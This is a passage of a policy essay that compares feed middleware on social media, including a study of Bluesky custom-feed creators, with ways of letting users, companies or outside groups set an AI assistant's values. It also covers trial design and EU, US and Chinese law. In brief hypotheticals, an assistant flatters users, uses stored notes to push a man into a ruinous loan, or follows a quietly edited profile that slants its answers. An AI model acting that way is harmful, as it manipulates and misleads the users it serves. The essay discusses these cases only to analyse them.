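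Lighter versions leave most of the work to the platform. In some of the feed experiments, a browser extension reordered posts the platform had already chosen. Block Party, a tool for Twitter, let people facing harassment block everyone who had liked or shared an abusive post. Tournesol asks volunteers to compare YouTube videos and turns their judgments into recommendations shown on YouTube.

### Objections and replies

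Most people may never choose a filter. Hogg and colleagues concede that most internet users rarely change their default settings. According to Singh, when the European Union made Microsoft show users a screen with a choice of browsers, the results hardly differed from those in countries without the screen. Zuckerman and Brickman reply that a tool can matter even if few people use it, because it shows a platform what is possible. They call middleware "a feature request with teeth". An early version of their tool, Gobo, showed users why each post was in their feed, and Facebook added a similar feature within a month. They doubt that Facebook copied it, but think that seeing the feature in use may have settled an internal debate, though the timing may also have been a coincidence.

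The legal scholar Olivier Sylvain thinks the problem is more basic than low demand. His *Middleware and the Illusory Promise of End-User Control* (2024) calls the campaign laudable but mostly speculative, and argues that it rests on a disproven theory that consumers can control their experiences online. Because platforms know far more than their users do, he would rather restrict how companies design their services and track people. *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control* (Tyler, 2026) describes a Columbia University event where Sylvain said that treating the user as the solution "doubles down on the problem we have now". Zuckerman conceded at the event that middleware was "partial, incomplete, imperfect" but thought it could help build the case for broader reform. A country could both limit tracking and let people choose their filters, so Sylvain and Zuckerman differ mainly on where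 reformers should put their effort.

Cost is a more practical obstacle. X users post perhaps 500 million items a day, and a service that replaced the site's whole ranking system would have to sort through them in a fraction of a second. Hogg and colleagues think this is well beyond a small startup. Their main proposal is for a few large services to index all the posts and for many small providers to build filters on top. Providers could also cover only a narrow set of accounts, or hide unwanted posts among those the platform has already picked, which takes far less computing. They suggest funding all this through subscriptions, a share of the platform's advertising income, or grants.

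A filter may also need data from people who never agreed to share it. If a man installs middleware for Facebook, his sister's private posts may go to the company that sorts his feed. Even if she chose a careful provider for herself, that wouldn't protect what she posts to him. Singh's reply draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. The sister already expects software to sort her posts for her brother, so a provider can do that without violating her privacy, as long as it doesn't also sell the posts to advertisers. Somebody has to check what providers do with the posts, so Singh also recommends a federal privacy law and suggests licenses or audits.

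Hogg and colleagues describe a technical solution in which the provider's software runs on the platform's own computers, so the provider never sees any posts. This would also solve much of the cost problem. But the platform would have to build and maintain the system, and it has little reason to do so unless it is paid or the law requires it.

That dependence on the platform is one way power could become concentrated again. Block Party had to withdraw its Twitter tool after Elon Musk bought the company and sharply raised the price of access to its programming interface. Facebook cut off the video service Vine after Twitter acquired it. Singh therefore wants the law to require platforms to give all outside providers access on the same terms, and to ban platforms from offering any ranking system of their own. Singh expects that without the ban, platforms would find technical ways to favor their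 own systems, and many users would stay with the familiar brand anyway.

The ban is the more drastic measure, because people who like their current feed would lose it. Singh accepts that the replacements might be clumsy at first, but argues that separation brings benefits later. The precedent is the breakup of the telephone monopoly AT&T in the 1980s. The industry eventually consolidated again, but in the technologies where AT&T's Bell companies had been active, patents rose by 19 percent a year relative to similar technologies where those companies had not been. This is decent evidence that a temporary breakup can encourage invention. It is little help in judging whether control over news and opinion would stay dispersed, which was the Stanford group's concern.

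The last objection is that people would choose their own echo chambers. Hogg and colleagues imagine a "QAnon feed", named after the conspiracy theory, and point out that a platform's warning labels reach everyone, while an outside fact-checker's labels reach only people who sign up. According to Tech Policy Press' *Progress Toward Re-Architecting Social Media to Serve Society*, Fukuyama agreed that this is a risk but said it is always present in American society. Singh replies that polarization is older than social media, and that filters would also protect people who don't want to see extremist material. That is true, but the people those filters would protect are the least likely to pick the QAnon feed.

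The feed experiments suggest that this danger is smaller than it sounds, since large changes in how much like-minded content people saw had little detectable effect on their opinions. Hogg and colleagues still propose testing whether a filter promotes posts that connect people across political divides or posts that drive them apart. Filters that scored badly could carry a warning, earn less from the platform or lose their certification. The researchers acknowledge that someone would have to choose the test and the passing score, and suggest public deliberation for the most controversial choices.

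### Who builds feeds on Bluesky

When the Stanford group made its proposal, nobody had tried middleware on a large scale. In 2023 the social network Bluesky began letting anyone create a "custom feed", a set of rules for choosing posts. These feeds are public, and other users can follow them. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of popular feed-building tools. In January 2026, they also collected data on 88,302 custom feeds made by 41,955 people.

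Nearly anyone can make a feed, but few feeds attract many users. Bluesky doesn't publish who follows a feed, so the researchers counted likes instead. About 44 percent of feeds had none. Among the rest, the median was three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The most popular had 50,757. Those 121 feeds made up 0.2 percent of feeds with any likes, but these figures imply that they received at least an eighth of all likes.

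The creators interviewed fell into two groups. Some mainly wanted to deliver useful posts, and often chose to "set it and forget it". Others were building a community. They compared the work to running a library, or described moderating disputes and welcoming newcomers. One had sent thousands of messages to potential members and admitted this was not sustainable. In about two-thirds of the 88,302 feeds, none of the latest posts (up to 500) came from the creator. Posts in feeds where the creator took part got a median of about 12 likes, reposts and replies, compared with fewer than two elsewhere. This doesn't show that the creators' work caused the activity, because creators may also be more willing to keep posting in a lively feed.

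Feeds are hard to maintain, partly because creators seldom hear from their followers and have to guess from usage figures whether a feed still works. Many creators also lack the skills to change their feeds. Most feeds select posts by keyword, using a compact code for text patterns. Some creators admitted they didn't understand this code, and one avoided changing the settings for that reason. Only three of the 24 creators had built their own systems.

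Almost nobody makes money from feeds. The most successful example, a large news feed, earned between $2,000 and $3,000 from advertisements in a year, and roughly half of that went to other development projects. Its owner approved every advertisement and kept them to about 2 percent of posts. Many creators thought it wrong to profit from other people's posts, or accepted payment only to cover their costs. One pointed out that followers could copy a basic feed and remove the advertisements. The developer of one major tool relied on about 150 donors and a single $1,000 grant from Bluesky, but donations stopped covering the server costs when traffic grew around the US elections.

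Power also remained concentrated where the Stanford group had wanted to open it up. Bluesky's own Discover feed had better data on what people clicked, although the company has begun to share some of it. Earlier research found that one outside tool hosted 85 percent of custom feeds in 2024. As Zhou and colleagues finished their paper, For You became the most-liked custom feed, and it personalizes posts much as the big platforms do.

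Followers also had little protection if a feed changed. One creator turned a joke feed into one about trans rights overnight while dozens of people still had it pinned to their apps. Another said someone could buy a popular feed for political purposes and "no one would ever know". Zhou and colleagues suggest showing followers examples of the posts a feed selects and rejects. Publishing the exact rules would be more transparent, but spammers could then add the right keywords to their posts to get them selected.

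The study did not interview people who only follow feeds, so it can't show how custom feeds affect what users believe. Its sample of feed creators was also not representative. Their feeds were mostly about art, games, books, science and hobbies, with two on news and one on a political topic. Still, the interviews give no sign that a free market in filters mainly produces partisan ones.

### Three designs for assistants

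An outside group could also influence an assistant. When Ruth asks a question, software could place the group's text ahead of it, as it does with her own instructions. The company's model would then write the answer, and a second outside program could check it before Ruth saw it.

The simplest design is a **community value profile**, a document that explains how a group wants an assistant to weigh competing considerations. Suppose an association of Catholic hospice nurses writes one for families. The nurses might ask the assistant to explain the difference between refusing a treatment and hastening death, mention the last rites, and never change a medical estimate to suit Church teaching. This profile would give Ruth far more guidance than the word "Catholic". It would also separate values from facts, which her own instruction didn't do.

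The group still has to agree on the text. OpenAI's experiment with public criteria showed how a short list can drop a minority's concerns, and a diocese could likewise leave out the views of Catholics who disagree with their bishop. If dissenters can publish their own profile, Ruth can compare it with the diocese's. The interviews that Edelman and colleagues propose could help a group write something more specific than slogans, as long as members approve the final wording.

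In the second design, which researchers call **modular pluralism**, a general model works with several small models, each trained on one community's writing. The general model can combine them in three ways, which match the three kinds of pluralism that Kazeev and Phan discuss. It can ask every small model for a comment and summarize the range of views, pass the question to the one the user has chosen, or blend their probabilities. For three communities, the blend is

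p(y|x) = w₁ × p₁(y|x) + w₂ × p₂(y|x) + w₃ × p₃(y|x),

where p₁ to p₃ are the small models' probabilities for an answer and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose a town is considering whether to close its main street to cars. The shopkeepers' model says yes 20 percent of the time, the parents' model 70 percent and the cyclists' model 90 percent. If these groups make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the town, the blend says yes 0.10 + 0.21 + 0.18 = 49 percent of the time. That may be a fair estimate of opinion in the town, but a summary of all three views would be more use to a resident who wants advice.

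Small models trained on a community's own essays might preserve arguments that a general model leaves out. Kim and colleagues found that general models gave repetitive reasons even when prompted to write from a particular person's viewpoint, and a community's essays may give a small model more material to use. But training takes computing power and a lot of text, which small communities may not have. Small models also store less factual knowledge, so the general model should supply the facts. And since the general model writes the summary, its maker still influences how each community is portrayed.

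A third design adds **terms that outsiders can contest**, because a profile affects people who never chose it. Suppose a farmers' union publishes a profile that says "Give weight to farm incomes" and "Treat this pesticide as harmless to bees." Local beekeepers could accept the first as a value and challenge the second as a factual claim. They would need access to the profile and to sample answers with and without it, and a way to submit evidence to someone who can order a correction.

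The reviewer can test profiles against the consistency rule from the discussion of limits, without having to decide how much farm incomes matter. If the assistant reports a lower risk to bees when the farmers' profile is on, the profile fails, however popular it is with farmers. But the rule doesn't determine who appoints the reviewer, and a company that did so would take back some of the power it had given users.

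### Which problems shrink and which grow

Cost falls the most, because a feed provider may have to sort millions of posts, while a value profile can be a page of text that one person writes in an afternoon and anyone can copy. Users can already paste a profile into their custom instructions, so a small group can supply one without special access to the company's systems.

The privacy problem also shrinks if the profile is only text, because the group sends it to the user and receives nothing back. The nurses' association would never learn what Ruth asked or see her relatives' messages. But if the association ran a live service that read each question and chose what to add, it could learn about Ruth's illness, her savings and her son's divorce, which is much more than most people post on social media. Reisman (2023), in *How Third-Party Social Media Middleware Can Protect Contextual Privacy*,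 argues for handling social media data through a highly privacy-protective architecture. For assistants, the equivalent would be for the company to apply the profile inside its own system and send nothing to the profile's author.

Demand could rise, since choosing a package takes less work than writing one, and this may increase fragmentation. By the earlier estimate, roughly 2 to 5 percent of users deliberately choose their own side. If a menu of packages raised take-up to 40 percent of users, and a quarter of those picked their own side's outlook, the share would be 10 percent. The 40 percent and the quarter are invented, but the result is above the break-even share of about 6 percent that applied when partisans were much more likely than others to discuss politics with an assistant. The effect would depend heavily on what the menu contained. On Facebook, offering people a menu of outlets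 from across the political spectrum led them to follow a more balanced mix.

Of the problems that grow, the biggest is the range of subjects a provider can influence. A feed provider decides which posts a person sees, but other people write those posts, and readers can usually see who wrote them. A profile can affect how an assistant reasons about almost anything, including subjects its authors never considered, so one written for questions about schools might change an answer about vaccines. Ruth would see one fluent answer, with no sign of which sentences came from the nurses' priorities and which from the model's training.

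That makes a change of ownership more dangerous too. Suppose 100,000 parents use a profile about raising babies that updates automatically, and a formula maker quietly buys it. One new sentence could bias every answer about feeding toward formula, and each parent would see only their own answers. The safest remedy is to keep users on the version they chose until they approve a new one. The AI company could show them which lines had changed and how a few sample answers would differ. Users may click through these notices, but journalists and rival groups could still read them.

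Neglecting a profile would also do more harm than neglecting a feed. An abandoned gardening feed may fill with spam, but an assistant using an abandoned profile could keep following medical guidance that doctors had since withdrawn. Many feed creators on Bluesky set their rules once and then left them alone, so a company should expect the same from volunteers who write profiles.

Thousands of groups could write profiles, but a few companies would still make the models that interpret them. Singh's first measure carries over fairly well, since a company could let outside profiles work on the same terms as its own personas, with the same limits on facts and illegal content. The ban on the company's own system is harder to apply because a platform can store posts without ranking them, while a model's training affects its answers before anyone adds a profile. An outside profile can therefore adjust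 the company's choices but not replace them, unless the group that wrote it also trains or selects its own model.

### Comparing the three suppliers

| Supplier | Effort for the user | Accountability | Manipulation risk | Likely spread of outlooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | High: they have to put their values into words and check the results | They can correct their own text, but nobody reviews its effect on others | Low from outsiders, but the assistant may flatter them or misread a slogan | Many small variations, mostly about practical help |
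| The company | Almost none | Outsiders can examine one public default, but users have no vote | One hidden change can affect everyone, and the company may profit from longer use | Narrow: one default and a few personas per company |
| An outside group | Low once they have found a package they trust | Good if members can replace the authors, poor if the author is anonymous | Hidden sponsors, quiet sales and unannounced edits | A few popular packages and many that hardly anyone uses |

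The last column is partly a guess. The prediction for outside groups assumes packages would spread as Bluesky's feeds have, and the prediction for users relies on the small survey in which nobody's main motive for customizing was political. If a political party promoted its own profile to millions of supporters, outside packages could produce two large camps instead of many small communities.

No supplier is best in every respect. The company's default suits people who don't want to think about settings, and it is the easiest for outsiders to audit. Writing your own instructions suits people who know what they want. Outside packages are most useful when a group, such as hospice nurses, has knowledge that the user and the company lack. They are least useful as party labels, because a user who wants a conservative or progressive assistant can already ask for one, and a party has an obvious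 interest in what the assistant says.

A company could therefore start with packages on subjects such as religion, disability, farming or end-of-life care, and hold back packages from political parties and campaigns until it has tested their effects. Each package should list its authors and funders, be readable in full, and have a review deadline. If nobody reviews it by then, the assistant should tell the package's users and offer to return to the default settings.

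## Monitoring the effects and applying the law

A company that holds back political packages until it has tested their effects can't rely much on ratings and complaints, because people tend to like an assistant that agrees with them and can't see the answers other people get. Before release, audits can compare the answers different users would get. But to find out whether a package divides its users, the company has to measure their beliefs before and after they get it, and compare any changes with those in similar people who are still waiting for it.

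### A release in stages

Suppose a company plans a menu with three options: a conservative assistant, a progressive one and one that presents several views. It could introduce the menu in four steps:

1. Audit the answers under each option and fix any that change factual claims.
2. Invite new users to join a study, and survey those who agree before they see the menu. Long-standing users are less suitable, because their assistants may already have influenced them.
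3. Give a randomly chosen half the menu at once and the other half a year later.
4. Survey both halves again after one, six and twelve months, before the second half gets the menu.

If an ugly election campaign makes everyone dislike the other party more, dislike will rise in both halves, and the difference between them will still reflect the menu. A company that released the menu to everyone on the same day could not separate its effect from the campaign's.

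The surveys should include the feeling thermometer, some policy questions, and factual questions with checkable answers, such as whether imports rose last year. For the factual questions, they should also ask which sources people would accept as settling the matter. The researchers should score each answer by how far it lies toward the person's own side. Otherwise, if Republicans moved right and Democrats moved left by the same distance, the average would not change and the researchers would miss the split. They should record accuracy separately, since the two parties can come to agree on something false.

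People in the two halves of the trial may know each other. If a woman with the progressive assistant repeats its arguments to a friend who is still waiting for the menu, the friend's opinions may shift too, and the trial will underestimate the effect. The company could reduce this problem by giving the menu to whole towns at a time, but it would then need more participants.

### How many people the trial needs

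The number of people in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²,

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent level, meaning a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the menu has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d if there is one. The top line comes to 15.68. For an effect of 0.05 SD, n is 15.68 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300 people per group. For 0.10 SD it is about 1,600, because doubling the effect cuts the sample to a quarter.

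These figures apply to the average difference between everyone who gets the menu, including people who ignore it, and everyone who doesn't. If few people use the menu, the trial therefore needs to be much larger.

| Share who use a partisan assistant because of the menu | Effect on those people | Average effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD | 1,600 |
| 100% | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD | 6,300 |
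| 50% | 0.05 SD | 0.025 SD | 25,000 |
| 20% | 0.05 SD | 0.01 SD | 157,000 |

Most users have memory on, but the earlier rough estimate of its effect on opinions was only 0.01 SD, so a trial of memory would also need about 157,000 people per group.

Adjusting for people's answers to the first survey can reduce the required sample. If their later answers have a correlation of r with their first ones, the adjustment multiplies the sample by 1 − r². Political opinions are fairly stable, and with an r of 0.8 the 6,300 falls to about 2,300. Assigning whole towns increases the required sample by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of participants per town and ρ measures how much more alike people in the same town are than people in different towns. With 100 participants per town and a ρ of 0.02, the 6,300 becomes about 19,000.

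### Deciding in advance what would change the policy

The team that built the menu may consider an effect of 0.04 SD trivial while critics find it alarming, so the company should write down, before the first survey, which result would lead to which decision. Suppose it decides to reject any menu that moves people 0.05 SD or more toward their own side on factual questions. With 6,300 people per group, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate.

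| Estimated shift toward own side | 95 percent interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 SD | −0.025 to 0.045 | Release the menu to everyone |
| 0.03 SD | −0.005 to 0.065 | Keep the second group waiting and enlarge the trial |
| 0.06 SD | 0.025 to 0.095 | Withdraw the two partisan options |

The middle row is the most open to abuse. A standard test would find no significant effect, and the company could announce that the menu is harmless, even though the data are also consistent with a shift above the company's own limit.

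The limit of 0.05 SD is a judgment about acceptable risk, and someone other than the product team should help set it. The company should also name one main outcome in advance, because if it tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level, it can expect about one false alarm. Factual disagreement is the best choice, because that is what the fragmentation claim predicts. The plan should include a separate test of people who often discuss politics with their assistants, with a sample large enough to give a clear answer.

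### Why outside researchers usually can't run it

A company can withhold a feature from randomly chosen users, see who keeps it switched on, and invite millions of people to take a survey. Outside researchers can build their own chatbot or ask volunteers to paste an instruction into an existing one, but they can't decide which of a company's users get a new feature. Cost is another obstacle, since surveying two groups of 6,300 people four times, at $10 per person each time, would cost $504,000. With two groups of 157,000, it would cost more than $12 million.

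The company also has a reason to prefer a reassuring answer. Meta dealt with part of this problem in its election experiments by giving academics the final say over the analysis. An assistant company could go further by letting outsiders write the plan and publish the results whatever they are. It would also need participants' consent. Facebook faced an outcry in 2014 over an experiment on the emotions of nearly 700,000 users who didn't know they were taking part.

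A law could require companies to do this, and the European Union has come closest to having one.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online services, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the law, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Its search function alone has 159.1 million EU users, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so they do not yet bind it as of December 2026.

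The most relevant of these duties concerns systemic risk. Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a designated company must assess the risks its service creates at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They include harm to civic discourse, elections and freedom of information. A menu of political values could well be such a feature. The company must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, and the regulation lists testing and adapting algorithms among the options. It does not specify a method, so a company could probably comply with a written analysis instead of a randomized trial.

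An independent auditor must check compliance every year. The company must publish the audit report and the risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit report, but may remove confidential information. Regulators can also require the company to give them data. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* names the European Commission and Ireland's Media Commission as those regulators for ChatGPT.

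Article 27 of the DSA, which covers recommender systems, requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations. If they offer several ranking options, they must let users switch between them at any time, in the place where the content appears. That would be a good rule for an assistant's values too, but it applies to platforms, not search engines.

Article 38 covers very large search engines, as Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems* shows. It requires them to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, which in EU law means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests or behavior. An assistant that guesses a woman's politics from her diesel vans is profiling her. But the *Digital Services Act* defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform". Read literally, that definition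 excludes search engines and would make Article 38's mention of them pointless, which is a good reason to read the definition more broadly. Even then, the rule fits ChatGPT's choice of web sources better than the sentences it writes from its training.

If Article 38 does apply, it protects users' choice to have no inferred settings but doesn't entitle them to an assistant with the values they want. ChatGPT's memory switches may already meet most of its requirements. The law also lets profiling remain the default, though guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) add that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge users toward the profiled one. A non-profiled option can still be hard to use. In *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, alleges that YouTube violates the rules on non-profiled options, easy switching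 and manipulative design.

### Whether the DSA covers a conversation

The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. The designation clearly covers search, but whether it covers ordinary conversation is uncertain. For example, according to a Politico report cited by Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

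The Princeton audit asked both kinds of question, and a slant toward the user's party could do the most direct harm in the second kind. The boundary is also hard for users to see. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT runs a search for 46 percent of queries. The software determines when to search, so a user's question could move in or out of the law's clearest coverage without the user changing anything.

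Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way around this. OpenAI must assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and the chat function is arguably one of those systems. Lorente and Gardhouse had argued before the designation that regulators should treat ChatGPT as a mix of search engine and platform, partly because users can build and share custom versions of it. If ChatGPT counted as a platform, Article 27 would apply. But Stan points out that so would safe harbor, which protects companies from liability for content that other people upload. Applying that protection to a chatbot would imply that someone other than the company had produced the chatbot's answers.

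The designation also opens some of OpenAI's data to researchers. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, vetted researchers can request data for studies of systemic risk under Article 40(4), and Article 40(12) lets others use whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Article 40(12) helps little here because conversations are private. Under Article 40(4), researchers could ask how many people use each setting, which would fill the gap in published figures on take-up, or ask for the results of OpenAI's own trials. They still couldn't decide who gets a setting, so the law doesn't let them run their own experiments.

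### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act covers conversation as well as search. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique meets three conditions. It must be intended to distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision; it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made; and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

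Maya's instruction to answer as a secular progressive falls well outside the ban, since she asked for it. An assistant that used stored notes about a man's fears to push him into a ruinous loan might fall within it. In between, an assistant that slightly changes its emphasis to suit the politics it guesses a user holds is probably outside the ban too, because nobody designed the slant to manipulate and significant harm would be hard to prove. The ban protects users from having their choices subverted, but it doesn't cover most configuration, and it would be very hard to apply to a small shift in the beliefs of millions of people.

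### Neutrality in AI that the US government buys

The US approach to political values in AI is narrower. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order signed on July 23, 2025, lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet two principles. First, models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. Second, developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

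The exception protects settings that users choose explicitly, so the model can write the progressive case against a tariff if a civil servant asks for it. Settings inferred from past conversations are harder to classify. The user did not, in any ordinary sense, ask for a slant that comes from an old conversation, and it may not be readily accessible to them either. But the order forbids only judgments that developers encode intentionally, so an accidental effect of memory might still comply.

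Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the model's specifications or test results, without handing over the model's weights. If a vendor fails to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. The order gives private citizens no right to sue over it. It also says the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market, so it does not cover the consumer assistants that most people use, although companies might apply the same rules to them to avoid maintaining two versions.

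The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should carry out the order. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the guidance as in force from March 11, 2026, and due to lapse on December 11, 2027. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticizes it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is especially weak for configurable assistants, because a vendor could test the default settings and never test the assistant with memory on.

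### China's limits on content

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, restrict user choice the most. Services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites the overthrow of the state or undermines national unity. These limits apply whatever a user writes in the settings, so a user in Shanghai can choose a cheerful or terse assistant but can't lawfully get one that argues for ending Communist Party rule. The rules also require companies to take steps to make generated content more accurate, which resembles Kazeev and Phan's floor. The political limits differ from that floor because they remove disagreements about values as well as false claims.

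China's rules also protect one choice that American federal law does not. Its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms require companies to let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and to let them select or delete the tags used to target them. The provisions count algorithms that generate content as recommendation technology, so they may well cover an assistant's memory. If so, a user could be entitled to delete the tag "interested in politics" but would still have no right to choose the assistant's political views.

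### Taking an assistant's memory elsewhere

Competition between companies protects users only if they can switch, and years of stored memories make switching harder. General privacy law comes closest to giving users a right to move those memories. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people receive the personal data they have "provided" to a company in a machine-readable format and pass it to another. It applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract.

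For Ruth, that should include her Catholic instruction and the messages she has typed. European regulators' guidance excludes data a company has inferred, so the company need not include a conclusion such as "probably conservative." Ruth can ask to see that conclusion under a separate right of access, but the company doesn't have to supply it in a form another assistant can import. California's privacy law goes further in one respect by counting inferences as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can request the ones a business has drawn about them.

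The EU's Digital Markets Act has a stronger rule, which requires the largest "gatekeeper" companies to provide continuous, real-time access to users' data. ChatGPT is not on the list of gatekeepers. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the law doesn't treat generative AI as a separate category but does cover search engines, and they think ChatGPT's new status makes a gatekeeper designation more plausible.

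These laws help users get their data out but don't require the next assistant to accept it or interpret it in the same way. Since much of an assistant's memory is ordinary text, Ruth could paste it into a new assistant within minutes. She should read it first, because if her old assistant wrongly recorded that she opposes divorce, the new one would start with the same mistake and wouldn't have the old conversation to show her where it came from.
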